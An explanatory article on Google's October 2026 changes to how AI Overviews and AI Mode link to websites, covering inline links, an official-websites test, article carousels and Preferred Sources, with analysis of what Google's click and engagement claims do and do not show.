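# Google's October 2026 changes to source links in AI Mode and AI Overviews

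## What Google changed on October 15, 2026, and how its AI answers link to websites

AI Overviews and AI Mode are Google Search features that answer queries with generated text. An AI Overview is a summary on the ordinary results page, usually above the list of results. AI Mode is a conversational search that gives longer answers and takes follow-up questions. Answers in both features link to websites, and on October 15, 2026, Google announced five changes to those links. In the announcement, *More ways to connect with the web from Search*, Hema Budaraju, a vice president of product management for Search, promised "clearer links, context about sources, and more" (Budaraju, 2026).

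Google is showing more inline links, which sit on words or phrases in the text of an answer, and placing them higher up. It is also testing an official-websites section, a block at the top of an answer with one or two links to the page a task requires. Article carousels, which are rows of cards linking to recent articles on a developing topic, are expanding to more countries and languages. Google is adding thumbnail images to the links to related articles at the end of some answers. On video results, it is testing creator and publisher names that link to a Search profile, a page on Google that presents the creator or publisher and their work.

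| Change | Place in the answer | Product | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More inline links, higher up | Inside the text | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Rolling out |
| Official-websites section | Top | AI Mode; reports differ on AI Overviews | In testing |
| Article carousels | Below an AI Overview, or within an AI Mode answer | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Expanding to more places and languages |
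| Related-article links with thumbnails | End | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Rolling out |
| Clickable creator and publisher names | On video results | AI Mode | In testing |

One cell of the table is uncertain because the test of the official-websites section certainly covers AI Mode but only may cover AI Overviews. 石井 (2026), in *Google「AI による概要/AI モード」情報源WEBページにアクセスしやすく*, an article on the Japanese site Jetstream, says the section appears in both products. Gangwar (2026), in *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites*, places it at the top of an AI Mode response. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Updates Links In AI Mode & AI Overviews Again*, reproduces Google's sample picture about an airline refund, which is also labeled AI Mode.

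Google also added thumbnails to the related-article links at the end of an answer, in a section it labels "Dive Deeper," according to Li (2026), in *Google AI Mode and AI Overview updates work to elevate links*. Separately, it is bringing its news carousels to more regions and languages. The two changes are easy to confuse because the carousel cards show images too, but those images are not new. The news agency AFP, in Deccan Chronicle's *Google Boosts News And Link Visibility in AI Mode* (2026), described the carousels as cards with headlines and images directly below an AI Overview. Carousels came to AI Mode by August 2026, according to Southern (2026), in *Google Brings Developing-Topic Link Carousels To AI Mode*.

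The size of these changes is hard to judge from Google's announcement. Google described "continued and substantial increases" in inline links, but Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Google adds more inline links across AI Search*, found no figure for how often such links appear or how much their number has grown. Google also didn't name the new carousel markets, give a timetable for the two tests or publish any data on clicks.

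Google had updated these links before, and Schwartz, who has covered Google Search for years, called the October update the "umpteenth." Google announced link updates in *New ways to connect to the web with AI Overviews*, published the year AI Overviews launched. *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) presented another set on May 6, 2026. A month later, Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* listed more inline links and previews of the linked websites among the improvements so far.

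### Who sees the answers

Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024 and AI Mode in March 2025. In July 2025, according to Google's *Q2 earnings call*, AI Overviews had more than 2 billion monthly users in over 200 countries and territories, while AI Mode was available only in the United States and India. By June 2026, Google reported over 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews. AI Mode became available globally in October 2025 and has since passed 1 billion monthly users, a figure chief executive Sundar Pichai repeated to investors in July 2026 (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*).

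The user count for AI Overviews measures how many people see them more than how many choose to use them. Google decides which queries get one, looking for cases where generative AI "can be especially helpful," such as when someone wants to quickly understand information from a range of sources. Users cannot switch the feature off, according to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, though they can select the Web filter after each search to see only text links. People who see a summary without asking for one therefore presumably count as users.

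Users originally had to open AI Mode themselves. It appears in a separate window and, according to AFP, gives a fuller answer with more links than an AI Overview. On a phone, users can now also press "Show more" at the bottom of an AI Overview, type a follow-up question and continue in AI Mode, which keeps the context of the original search. Pichai describes "one seamless Search experience" across the two. A person who asks follow-up questions this way sees several AI answers, each with its own links, before returning to the ordinary list of results, if they return at all.

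### From a query to an answer with links

A traveler might type, "My airline moved my flight by five hours, can I get my money back?" An ordinary search engine matches that query against its index (a stored catalog of web pages) and ranks the pages that fit, while producing an AI answer takes more steps.

Google first splits the question into several narrower searches, a technique it calls query fan-out. For the traveler, these might cover the refund rules in their country, the airline's policy on schedule changes, how long a delay must be to qualify, and how to file a claim. Google runs these searches at the same time, without showing them to the traveler, and collects pages for each. In *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, Google says the purpose is to dive "deeper into the web to find the most relevant sites."

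A language model then writes the answer, drawing on the pages Google has just retrieved as well as what it learned in training. Engineers call this use of retrieved text grounding. It makes errors less likely but does not eliminate them. Google warns on its help page that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes" and advises users to open the supporting links and check. The links therefore let readers verify the text, in addition to sending visitors to websites.

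In the last step, Google adds the links, some on phrases in the text and others in a carousel or a list at the end. The October changes mostly affect this step. They change where links appear, how they look and how many there are. They also make the carousels favor articles from a user's Preferred Sources, the sites the user has asked to see more often in news results.

Fan-out changes which websites have a chance of a link. A small site with one good page on filing claims might rank far down for the traveler's full question, yet come first for the narrower search about claims. A site that ranks well for the full question may be less likely to get a link if it has little on any of the question's parts. Longer questions give Google more to split, and Pichai said in October 2026 that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional searches, Kanchwala reported in *Google's AI Push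 Is Lifting Search*.

### Impressions, clicks and visits

Discussions of search traffic often use four terms. An impression is one appearance of a link in search results, whether or not anyone clicks it. The click-through rate is clicks divided by impressions. A referral is a visit to a website through a link on another site, in this case Google. A zero-click search is one in which the user clicks no result.

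In an invented example, 1,000 people each search once for airline refunds in one month, and a consumer-advice website's page on the subject appears once in each person's results. The page gets 1,000 impressions. Forty people click its link, so the website receives 40 referrals and the click-through rate is 40 / 1,000, or 4%. Another 360 people click through to other websites. The remaining 600 click nothing, so 60% of the searches are zero-click.

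The next month, Google starts linking to the page in AI answers to related questions as well. Impressions rise by half to 1,500, but many readers get what they need from the answer, and the click-through rate falls to 2%. The website now gets 30 visits, a quarter fewer than before. To keep the original 40, it would have needed a click-through rate of about 2.7%.

An owner who could see only impressions would think the second month was a success. Website owners are in a similar position, because the reports on AI answers that Google began offering them in June 2026 count impressions but not clicks. More links raise impressions almost by definition, but whether they raise referrals depends on whether readers click them. An increase in links is therefore weak evidence of an increase in visits.

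Some clicks keep the user on Google rather than sending them to another website. This happens when someone asks a follow-up question in AI Mode or clicks a creator's name in the new video test. Schwartz pointed out that the creator's name links to a Search profile, which is a Google page. The creator's own website gets a visit only if the user clicks again from there.

### Why websites depend on these visits

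Most websites that people find through Google earn money only when someone visits. News sites show readers advertisements and ask some of them to subscribe, and shops need customers to reach their product pages. NPR's *Ask AI or just Google it* (2026) named online shops, web advertisers and news organizations as businesses that depend on traffic from Google. Critics fear an outcome they call "Google Zero," in which AI queries replace web search and websites lose the visits that came from it.

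A summary can replace a visit when the visitor wanted only a piece of information. If the AI answer tells the traveler that a five-hour change qualifies for a refund, the consumer-advice site may have supplied that fact without getting a visit. The site did the research and writing, but the reader stayed on Google and saw any ads there. A summary is less likely to replace a visit when the answer can't complete the task. The traveler still has to submit the claim on the airline's own site, a need that the official-websites section addresses. How much a website could lose therefore depends a good deal on whether it publishes information or lets people do something.

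Google says its AI features help websites because people who use them are more satisfied and search more often, and because the answers are a "jumping-off point" for exploring the web. The company's results give some support to the claim that people search more. Pichai told investors in July that AI Mode and AI Overviews bring additional queries, and in October he reported the strongest yearly growth in searches in five years. But more searches help websites only if enough of them lead to visits. If AI answers halve the share of searches that lead to a website, the number of searches has to double to keep referrals level, and even a 10% fall in that share requires an 11% rise in searches.

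Google has published only round figures for the number of visits it sends to websites. Stein and Zaidi (2025) wrote in *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships* that Search and many other Google products send out billions of clicks per day. Seven months later, Pichai said that the AI features in Search send billions of clicks to websites every week. Two billion clicks a week, the least that "billions" allows, would be less than one click a week for each of the 2.5 billion people who use AI Overviews in a month, though the actual figure could be several times higher. Neither statement includes an estimate of how many clicks the same searches would have produced without an AI answer, which is what website owners would most like to know.

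## Links inside the text of the answer

Google's October change puts more links in the text of the answer and places them higher up. Position matters because people can stop reading at any point. If a traveler whose flight was rescheduled learns from the first two lines that a refund is due and stops there, they won't click a link in the last paragraph.

Google said it had already made "continued and substantial increases" to the presence of inline links, Abu-Fadel reported. The higher placement was still to come in October, when Li said that "moving forward" inline links would appear "higher up in responses more frequently." At least some of the increase in links therefore came before the October 15 announcement, and comparing link counts from the week before it with those from the week after would miss that part.

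"Presence" is also ambiguous, because Google's wording could mean that more answers have inline links or that the same answers have more of them. Suppose five out of ten answers have two inline links each and the other five have none. Google could double the total by adding two links to each answer that has none, so that every answer has links, or by adding two more to each answer that already has them, which would leave half of the answers without any.

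Google gave no starting figure, so "substantial" could describe a rise from 2% of answers to 6% or from 30% to 90%. It also did not say how much higher the links now sit. Abu-Fadel noted that Google did not explain how it will judge whether the changes succeed, beyond promising to keep refining them "based on what works best."

Google had increased inline links before. In August 2025, Robby Stein, a vice president of product for Google Search, wrote on X that "our long term north star is to show more inline links," Search Engine Journal reported. Google announced more of these links in December 2025 and May 2026 but did not give a figure either time.

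### Redesigns from December 2025 to May 2026

Many links in earlier AI answers did not lead straight to a website. In AI Mode, small link icons followed the statements. A comparison in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Tests Hover Style Inline Links* shows that clicking an icon only highlighted the matching sources in a list on the right of the screen. The reader then had to click again there. Similar icons in AI Overviews opened a side panel. In 2025 Google also began underlining some words in AI Overviews, but those words linked to a new Google search, according to Search Engine Land's *Google officially rolls out links in AI Overviews*.

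In his August 2025 post, Stein justified changing this by saying that people are more likely to click a link when it appears in the response itself with some context around it. The redesigns that followed mostly added context, moved links closer to the text, or did both.

The first came on December 10, 2025, and covered only AI Mode. Stein and Zaidi announced more inline links, a new design for them, and "contextual introductions," short statements of why a link might be worth visiting. Google's example was a search about vintage home decor on a budget. Search Engine Roundtable later added a live example to *Google AI Mode Links Updated & Adds Contextual Introductions* (2025), and thought the introductions might have rolled out in February 2026.

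In February 2026 Google added pop-up lists of sources to both AI Mode and AI Overviews on desktop computers. A list appears when a reader moves the pointer over a group of links, and it shows site names, favicons (the small logos that browsers display for websites) and short descriptions, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Says Links Will Be More Visible In AI Overviews*. Readers can open a source from the pop-up with one click, whereas AI Mode had required one click on the icon and another in the list at the side. Phone users got only the update's other change, larger and more descriptive link icons.

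In March, the search consultant Brodie Clark spotted a test in AI Mode that applied the same pop-up to links on brand names. These links had previously opened the brand's website directly, but in the test they opened a card, and the user had to click again to reach the site. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Tests Changing Some Links To Overlay Cards* (2026) predicted fewer direct clicks and suggested that Google might want these links to match the February design. Google did not include the change in its May announcement.

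Two of the five updates that Budaraju announced on May 6, 2026, concerned inline links. One put more links right next to the text they relate to. The other added a desktop preview that appears when the reader hovers over a single inline link and shows details such as the website's name or the page's title. Google said it had seen that people "might hesitate to click a link" when they are unsure where it goes. Its example image shows a search for where to renew a passport, with a preview identifying a US Department of State page. Imitation sites are a worry for passport applications, so the site's name may matter more to the reader than anything else about the link.

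Google had tested some of the May changes in public before announcing them, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Improves Links Within AI Mode & AI Overviews In 5 Ways* (2026). Google gave no rollout details for most of them, as Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Search Now Shows More Links* pointed out. It is therefore hard to say when a given user would first have seen links beside the text.

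### A link beside a bullet point

Google illustrated the May change with a search about cycling the California coast. The answer has bullet points on the route, including the recommended direction (north to south), the terrain and the daily mileage. A link to a Pacific coast bike touring guide appears next to the bullet about terrain, and a link to a blog post with training suggestions appears next to the one about mileage.

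Readers see a link beside a bullet while they are thinking about the linked page's subject. A cyclist worried about hills sees the touring guide, and one who doubts their fitness after reading the daily mileage sees the training blog. If the sources were in a side panel, the cyclist worried about hills would have to open it, read the titles and guess which page discussed them. The guide and the blog would also be in the same list, where a reader might choose only one of them.

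The example also suggests that a link beside a statement is not always its source. Google presents these links as a way to "dig deeper," and a post about training could help someone prepare for long days of riding without containing the mileage in the bullet. A reader who opens the link to check that figure might not find it. This matters to readers who take the link as evidence, but hardly matters to the website, which gets the visit either way.

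### Google's claim that the design is "more engaging"

When Google rolled out the pop-ups in February, Stein wrote that Google's testing showed the new interface "is more engaging, making it easier to get to great content across the web." In *Google is making source links a bit more clickable in AI Overviews*, Schoon welcomed the change because critics had accused Google of "burying" links. Search Engine Roundtable also considered it an improvement but wanted to see the data.

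Stein's post had a screenshot of the design and this one sentence about the tests. Google did not publish how many people took part, how long the tests ran, how large the difference was or how it defined "engaging." The definition matters most, because the pop-up opens by itself when the pointer passes over a group of links. For example, five of 100 readers might click an icon in the old design, while 30 of 100 open a pop-up in the new one, some of them by accident. If three readers went on to a website in each case, a test that counted everyone who interacted with the links would show a sixfold rise, but websites would get no more visits. The claim would mean much more if Google counted visits to websites, but Stein did not say what it counted.

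Google said in May that early testing found people "significantly more likely to click" links labeled as their news subscriptions, though it also gave no figure for that claim. It cited no test of clicks on the inline links in December, May or October. In October, Google again listed "engaging" among its goals, saying it wanted exploring the web to be "simpler, more visual, and more engaging."

On December 1, 2026, Google added clicks and click-through rates from AI Overviews and AI Mode to Search Console, its free reporting service for website owners, according to Southern (2026), in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*. The AI reports Google introduced in June did not include clicks. Each owner can see data only for their own site, and Google has not published the results of its February tests.

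### Independent counts

Nobody appears to have published a count of inline links per answer from before and after October 15. The closest figure comes from *38% of AI Overview Citations Pull From The Top 10* (Linehan, 2026), a study by the search-software company Ahrefs. It found 4 million web addresses in the AI Overviews on 863,000 results pages, or about 4.6 cited pages per results page. But a cited page can appear in the side panel as well as in the text, and the study came out in March, before the May and October changes.

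Peec AI, a company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers, has published two sets of figures that bear more directly on Google's statements. The first, on the presence of links, supports Google. *Google AI Overviews Showing More External Links* (Schwartz, 2026), published on September 23, includes a chart by Malte Landwehr of Peec AI in which the share of AI Overviews with external links in their text rises from almost zero to more than 25%. This fits Google's description in October of increases already under way. Schwartz wrote that the result "doesn't 'feel' right," since nearly everything else he reports is about Google linking out less. He also disclosed a small investment in Peec AI, though that would give him a reason to promote its data rather than doubt it.

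The other set concerns link position and conflicts with what Google announced. In 76.8% of the AI Overviews that Peec AI recorded on September 21, the first inline link came in the top third of the text. By November 20 the figure had fallen to 51.8%. *Google Pushing Links In AI Overviews Further Down The AI-Generated Answer* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes David Konitzny of Peec AI, who saw two noticeable drops, around October 9 and October 30. The first came just before Google's announcement and the second two weeks after it. If Google had moved links up in most AI Overviews by late November, the figure should have risen. *Der erste Link in AI Overviews rutscht laut Peec AI weiter* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports the same decline from the same data, so it is not a second measurement.

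The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. In late September, only about a quarter of AI Overviews had external links in their text, yet in the same week about three quarters supposedly had an inline link in the first third. Peec AI may have excluded AI Overviews without links from the second figure. It may also have counted more kinds of links for that figure, such as source icons or underlined words that lead to another Google search. Schwartz did not report whether the company did either, how many answers it checked, or for what queries.

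If Peec AI did leave out the AI Overviews without links, its figures and Google's statement could both be right. Suppose 25 of every 100 AI Overviews had inline links in September, and 19 of those 25 (76%) had the first link in the top third. By November, Google has added links to another 25, but only seven of those have a link that high. Now 26 of the 50 AI Overviews with links (52%) have an early one. The share has fallen by almost a third, but a user is more likely to see an early link, because 26 of every 100 AI Overviews have one instead of 19. These numbers are invented, and they require the share of AI Overviews with links to double in two months, which no published figure shows.

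A change in answer length could also affect Peec AI's figure. A first link on the fourth line is in the top third of a 15-line answer but not of a nine-line one, so shorter answers would lower the figure even if Google left every link on the same line. The data cover only AI Overviews, but Google also promised higher placement in AI Mode, where answers are longer and a link near the end is further from where the reader starts.

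The plainest reading of Konitzny's figures is that links in AI Overviews moved down during the weeks when Google said it was moving them up. This is a reason to doubt Google's claim about placement, but not enough to reject it. Comparing the share of all AI Overviews with a link to an outside website in the first third, on the same queries in September and November, would nearly settle the question for that product.

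## The test of an official-websites section at the top of the answer

Google is testing a section of official websites that appears before the text of an answer and explains why its links are useful. The test is meant for people who want to complete a task or need exact information. According to *Google gibt Links in der KI-Suche mehr Gewicht* (2026), an article in the Swiss IT magazine Netzwoche, the test mainly concerns searches for which only one or two official websites matter.

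That condition rules out many searches. Hundreds of websites could help someone plan a bike ride along the California coast, and none of them is official. But a person renewing a US passport has to deal with the State Department, however many other sites explain the process. Some facts also have an official source. Many websites may list a museum's opening hours, but the museum's own site is most likely to have the current ones.

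The explanation resembles the "contextual introductions" that Google announced for AI Mode in December 2025, which help a reader choose among several links. With only one or two links there is little to choose from, so the explanation mainly has to state what the reader can do on the page. Schwartz describes links to the "right web page," which for an airline refund would be the page with the claim form. A link to the airline's home page would leave the passenger to find the form in the menus.

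### From a refund question to the claim form

Google's sample picture shows an AI Mode answer about an airline refund. In an invented example of such a search, the traveler whose flight moved by five hours doesn't name the airline in the original question, so Google can't tell from it which airline's official website to show. Google could link to the aviation regulator's page on passenger rights or ask which airline it was.

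Suppose the traveler names the airline and asks how to claim a refund. Google runs its narrower searches and finds the airline's refund page. The answer opens with a link to that page and a note that passengers can request refunds for changed flights there. A second link might lead to the regulator. The text below the links covers who qualifies and how long a refund takes. The traveler clicks the first link, enters a booking number and submits the claim, perhaps without reading the text.

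An answer that only summarized the procedure might tell the traveler to open the airline's website, go to the refunds page, enter the booking number and wait for an email. Even if these steps were correct, the traveler would still have to find the page. They might spot a link further down or go through the airline's menus. They might also search again and end up on the site of a company that files claims for a share of the money, or on a site that imitates the airline's.

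A direct link to the airline's real refund page can still be wrong for a particular traveler. Someone who booked through an online travel agency may have to claim from the agency, because the agency took the payment. Google can't know this from a question that mentions only the airline, but it could state in the explanation that the form is for tickets bought directly. Without that warning, the traveler may fill in the form and then learn that they have to start again elsewhere.

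### AI Mode alone, or AI Overviews too?

Reports differ on whether the test covers AI Overviews as well as AI Mode. Gangwar placed the section in AI Mode but also mentioned a new display in "Search AI experiences," which would include both. Netzwoche placed it at the start of AI answers in general.

The test of the official-websites section certainly covers AI Mode, which the sample picture shows, and likely covers AI Overviews, though nobody has published an example of the section there. The reports all paraphrase the same Google announcement, which was probably worded generally. However, Netzwoche and Schwartz both limit another October test, the clickable names on videos, to AI Mode, and neither puts that limit on the official-websites section. If Google had restricted both tests, at least one of the two would probably have mentioned it.

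The section would make more difference in AI Mode than in AI Overviews. A user who sees an AI Overview can scroll down to the ordinary results, where the airline's refund page may well be near the top. In AI Mode, a user who can't find the page through the answer has to ask again or go back to ordinary search.

### How Google decides that a site is official

Google has said little about this test. Netzwoche, Gangwar and Schwartz report no definition of "official" from the announcement, and no way for a website owner to claim that status or challenge Google's choice.

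In its documentation for website owners, including *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, Google has explained more about how it chooses links for AI answers in general. Petrarca (2026) reports in *Google’s New Documentation Reveals How AI Search Selects and Ranks Web Pages* that Google's ordinary ranking systems and quality signals influence which websites appear, but mentions no separate test for official sites.

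Ordinary ranking would probably not be enough to identify official websites. A consumer guide to airline refunds may be clearer and more relevant to the question than the airline's page, so it could easily rank higher, but it can't issue a refund. To pick the airline's page, Google has to work out who runs each website and which ones can carry out the task.

Identifying the right official website is fairly easy for a company name, because most people who search for "Apple" want the same site. It is harder for a task such as renewing a driver's license in the United States, because the person needs their own state's site and may not have named the state in their search. A passenger making a claim may have bought a ticket from one airline and flown with another. A second link would help here, since each airline has an official site and the passenger may not know which one handles the claim.

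A mistake in this section could also do more harm than a poorly chosen inline link. People often enter passport details or card numbers on the sites where they complete such tasks. If they trust Google to have picked the official site, they have less reason to check the address, which would help an imitation site that got into the section. Google's documentation for site owners covers what to do when an AI answer misattributes their content, which is a different problem from an airline losing its place to an imitator.

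### Searches for one particular website

According to Netzwoche, Google says the test builds on an existing feature that shows a particular website first when a user is looking for it. Such a search is called navigational. Someone who types "Amazon" into Google, for example, usually wants to go to Amazon's website and finds searching quicker than typing the address. The traveler with the rescheduled flight also needs one particular page, but may not know it exists. The October test gives both users a link at the top of the answer.

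Generated text is less useful in a navigational search because the user mostly wants to leave Google. *google ai search adds more links for publishers and users* gives "Google AI Search blog May 2026" as an example of a search for a specific source, which may return a more traditional page of links.

Yet in September 2026, AI Overviews were appearing for many large brand names. The search specialist Chris Long tested about 100 brands, including Reddit, Salesforce, Amazon and Adobe, and got an AI Overview for 93% of them. Schwartz (2026) reported Long's result on September 30 in *Google AI Overviews Showing For Many Large Brand Names*. Schwartz had tried several names the day before and also got AI Overviews, except for news publications and Google's own name.

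The 93% is a rough figure. Long chose the brands, and they were large, so the result may not hold for a local plumber or a small software company. The figure also comes from a single round of tests. Long had reported AI Overviews on brand searches about two years earlier, and Schwartz's headline described them as returning, so how often they appear may vary over time.

Where the AI Overview appears matters more to a brand than whether there is one. In most of the examples, it came below the company's own result, and Schwartz had to scroll to find it for Apple, Samsung and Wikipedia, among others. Someone who wants Apple's website can click the first result without seeing the summary. For Adobe, the AI Overview was at the top of the page, where it could delay people going to Adobe's site or answer their question before they got there. This is why Schwartz minded the lower ones less.

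### The navigational card of December 2026

AI Mode got its own feature for navigational searches in December. *Google AI Mode Navigational Site Feature* (Schwartz, 2026) shows a search for "Apple" that returns a card resembling the first listing in ordinary search. The card links to the company's website and has site links to individual pages within it. Rajan Patel, Google's vice president of engineering for Search, confirmed the feature on X on December 4: "We just rolled out that navigational site feature in AIM [AI Mode]."

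The card sometimes appears without an AI answer below it. Sachin Patel, who first spotted the feature, had reported on Search Engine Watch that AI Mode was dropping other content for brand searches. Rajan Patel replied that "the intent is to show a response with further context below it." He didn't know why the response was sometimes missing and offered to find out whether it was "a bug or just some non-determinism."

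Non-determinism means a system can give different results for the same input. Language models often choose among likely words partly at random, so two people who ask the same question can get different answers. Similar randomness may affect whether AI Mode writes anything below the card. If so, a user who searches for "Apple" twice might get an answer only once. If the cause is instead a bug, Google could fix it, and the answer should then appear every time.

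The missing text hardly matters to someone who just wants Apple's website. But other websites could lose links, because an answer about Apple might link to product reviews or news reports, while a card on its own links only to Apple.

The card and the October test both put a link to an official website at the top, but they serve different searches:

| | October test | December card |
|---|---|---|
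| What the user wants | To complete a task or find exact information | To reach a particular website |
| Links at the top | One or two, to the page the user needs | One website, with links to pages within it |
| Text | An explanation of why the links are useful | An AI answer below the card, sometimes missing |
| Product | AI Mode, and probably AI Overviews | AI Mode |
| Status when reported | In testing | Rolled out |

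Rajan Patel didn't connect the card to the October test. The card looks more like the older feature that the test builds on, which shows a website first when someone searches for it. In October, Google described that feature as already existing, whereas Patel said in December that the card had only just rolled out in AI Mode. Google may have meant ordinary search in October and since brought the feature to AI Mode. The card isn't evidence that the October test succeeded or that Google has ended it.

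### Who gets the visit

Government agencies have perhaps the most to gain from the official-websites section. They don't depend on advertising, and they want people to reach the real application form before an imitator charges them for it. Brands also benefit when people looking for them arrive directly. In March, Google tested the opposite approach for brand names in AI Mode, with a card that added a click between the link and the brand's site.

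For an airline, the gain is more mixed. A passenger who quickly finds the refund form costs the airline money, although they may also save it a phone call. Airlines most want visits from people about to buy a ticket, and AI Mode seems less likely to link those people to an airline's site. In *Google AI Mode Only Shows Links To Google Flights*, Schwartz (2026) describes trying a number of searches for flight information over a weekend. Every time, the only links in the answers went to Google Flights. Schwartz added sarcastically that this would please the people behind the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms can favor their own services.

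This was one person's test, and Schwartz didn't say how many searches it included. Google has also begun handling hotel bookings itself. Sood (2026) reports in *Google is turning AI Mode into an all-in-one travel agent* that users in the United States can choose a room in AI Mode and pay with Google Pay through supported partners. A user who books this way doesn't need to visit the hotel's website, even though it may be as official as an airline's refund page. The official-websites section may therefore be most useful for tasks that Google can't complete itself, such as refunds and passports.

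Some of the visits the section produces also won't be new. A traveler who needs a refund form will often reach the airline's website anyway, through a second search or by typing the address. If the section only saves them those steps, the airline's clicks from AI Mode would rise while its clicks from ordinary search fell, and a website owner who looked only at the AI figures would overestimate the gain.

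Guides and news sites that explain the same task are more likely to lose visits. Many people read a guide to airline refunds on the way to the refund form, and they can skip the guide if the answer links to the form at the top. Google may still link to the guide in the text below, but some readers will leave before they reach that link.

Other sites would keep the readers whom the official page serves badly. An airline's page can explain how to submit a claim, but the airline also decides whether to pay it, so it has little reason to help passengers argue with a refusal or to tell them they could insist on cash instead of a voucher. A consumer-advice site can do both. Those passengers may not look for one until the airline has turned them down, and by then they will be searching Google for something different.

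## Carousels of recent articles and Preferred Sources

Google shows a carousel of recent articles for some questions like whether an airline's pilots will strike next week. Official pages are little help with such questions. The airline, for instance, may have said nothing yet, and news sites probably have the latest news.

Google introduced the carousel in May 2026 for "some searches when you have a question about a developing topic." Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* doesn't define a developing topic but gives the example of a question about "Super El Niños." Robby Stein later gave the example of a search about gold bars recently discovered in Belgium. More news could follow on both topics.

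In Stein's AI Mode example, the carousel appears near the top of the answer, between two parts of the text. Southern reported that it shows three cards, each with an image, headline, source name and publication date. In AI Overviews, the cards appear directly below the summary. Google says it puts some text first because people who search for these topics often want to read an article, and a little context and a range of options help them choose one. The dates also help, because a summary of strike talks can become outdated within hours.

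In the same May announcement, Google promised a similar carousel of forum and social media posts for searches where people want to hear from others. Its example was a question about Chonkers the sea lion. News publishers may not welcome this carousel, because it could take clicks from news articles.

### From the United States to unnamed countries

Google announced the carousels for AI Overviews and AI Mode in May, which is the date Gangwar gives for them, but they appeared later. The search specialist Lily Ray spotted the carousel in AI Overviews in late June. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Begins Rollout Of Top Stories Carousel In AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed the sighting, but only in some browser sessions. On July 17, Google said the carousel was fully live for people searching on phones in the United States. The carousel reached AI Mode on August 25, when Stein announced it on X.

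In October Google extended the carousels to more regions and languages but didn't name them. An AFP report in Deccan Chronicle says the expansion is worldwide, though that may be a loose reading of the same announcement. The only hint of a specific country is a sample picture that Schwartz labels "India." A publisher in Brazil whose clicks from Google rose in November can't tell from these sources whether its readers had begun to see the carousel.

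### How a reader picks a site

The carousels prioritize articles from a reader's Preferred Sources, a setting that Google introduced about a year before the carousels. In the original method for choosing a source, the reader searches for news, scrolls to Top Stories (a block of recent articles on the ordinary results page), clicks a star icon and selects a website, according to Website Builder Expert's *Loyal Readers Can Now Favorite Your Content on Google*. Readers can also add sites in Google Search's personalization settings.

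Many readers will never open those settings, so Google gives publishers ways to ask readers to add them as preferred sources. PPC Land's *Google updates preferred sources guide doubling publisher click through rates* (2026) describes links that publishers can put on their own pages and downloadable buttons in 16 languages. Southern's *Google Expands Personalization Across Search, Discover & News* (2026) reported that Google added a button publishers can embed in August 2026. In October, Google was also testing a "Source preferences" button in AI Mode's panel of sources, which opens the reader's list. Readers can add or remove sites there, according to Schwartz's *Google AI Mode Citations With Source Preferences For Preferred Sources* (2026).

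Suppose a reader worried about the pilots' strike has picked a regional newspaper as a preferred source. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Adds Preferred Sources Help Docs* (2026) quotes Google's advice to site owners, which says that content from a selected site is "more likely to appear." The newspaper still needs a recent article on the strike. If it has one, Google may show that article in Top Stories in place of a national outlet's, with a label marking it as preferred.

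Google's May announcement said that, in AI answers, links to a reader's chosen sites would carry a "Preferred" label and the carousel would "highlight" those sites. By October, Google was saying that the carousel would prioritize them, according to both Gangwar and AFP. The change matters to a newspaper because priority can get an article into the carousel, while a label helps only if Google was already going to show the article. Google has not said whether a reader's choices also affect which pages the language model draws on when it writes the answer.

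Google began testing Preferred Sources in June 2025 in Search Labs, its program for experimental features. It launched the setting in the United States and India that August, expanded it worldwide in December, and made it available in every Search language by the end of April 2026. Google added the setting to AI Overviews and AI Mode in May.

On December 1, 2026, Google merged Preferred Sources into a new feature called Favorites, announced in *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates* (Loew, 2026). Favorites also replaces the "follow" button in Discover, the feed of articles in Google's mobile app. *Google Favorites Combines Preferred Sources & Follow* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google as saying that existing choices carry over automatically. Someone who followed a newspaper in Discover will therefore also see it favored in Top Stories and AI answers, without asking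 for it. The new label in AI Mode says "Favorite" and has a blue checkmark.

### Seven times an unknown number

Google said in October that the number of people using Preferred Sources had grown more than sevenfold since the start of 2026. It did not give the number for either date, and no total appears to have been published since.

It is hard to judge the setting's reach from the sevenfold increase alone, because Google gave no total. If one million people used the setting in January, about seven million did by October, or roughly 0.3% of the 2.5 billion people who use AI Overviews in a month, and most publishers could ignore it. If 50 million people used it in January, the October figure would be 350 million, or 14%, and a newspaper would have strong reason to ask its readers to use it.

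The growth also looks larger because it is measured from January, when the setting had been available worldwide for only a few weeks and not yet in every language. Some of the later users could not have chosen a site earlier. Google did not define "user," so a person who picked one website in March and forgot about it may count the same as someone who clicks on preferred sites every morning.

Keverenge (2026), in *Google's new Favorites feature unifies your preferred sources across Search and Discover*, repeats the sevenfold figure in December, but for "usage" in 2026. Either growth had slowed since October or Google reused the number. Later figures will be even harder to interpret because everyone who followed a publisher or creator in Discover now has a Favorite, so part of any jump Google reports in 2027 may come from the merger.

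Google says people had selected more than 345,000 different websites in May and more than 600,000 by August, an increase of about 74% in three months. The selections extend far beyond a few famous newspapers, but these totals don't measure how many people made them. If each person picked four sites and no two people picked the same one, 150,000 people would account for all 600,000. The real number is surely much higher, since many people will have picked the same popular sites.

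### Clicks on preferred sites

Google says people are "twice as likely to click through to a Preferred Source." This is the most direct evidence Google has offered that the setting sends visits to publishers, but it has two serious weaknesses.

One reason readers may click more often on Preferred Sources is that they choose sites they already like. Suppose a reader clicks on a regional newspaper's articles 10% of the times they appear, and on other outlets' articles 5% of the time. The reader then makes the newspaper a Preferred Source without changing how often they click. Google could truthfully report that this person is twice as likely to click on a preferred site, even though the setting had no effect. To measure the effect, Google could hide the label from a random half of the people who had chosen a site and compare their clicks with those of the other half. Google hasn't said whether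 it ran a test like this.

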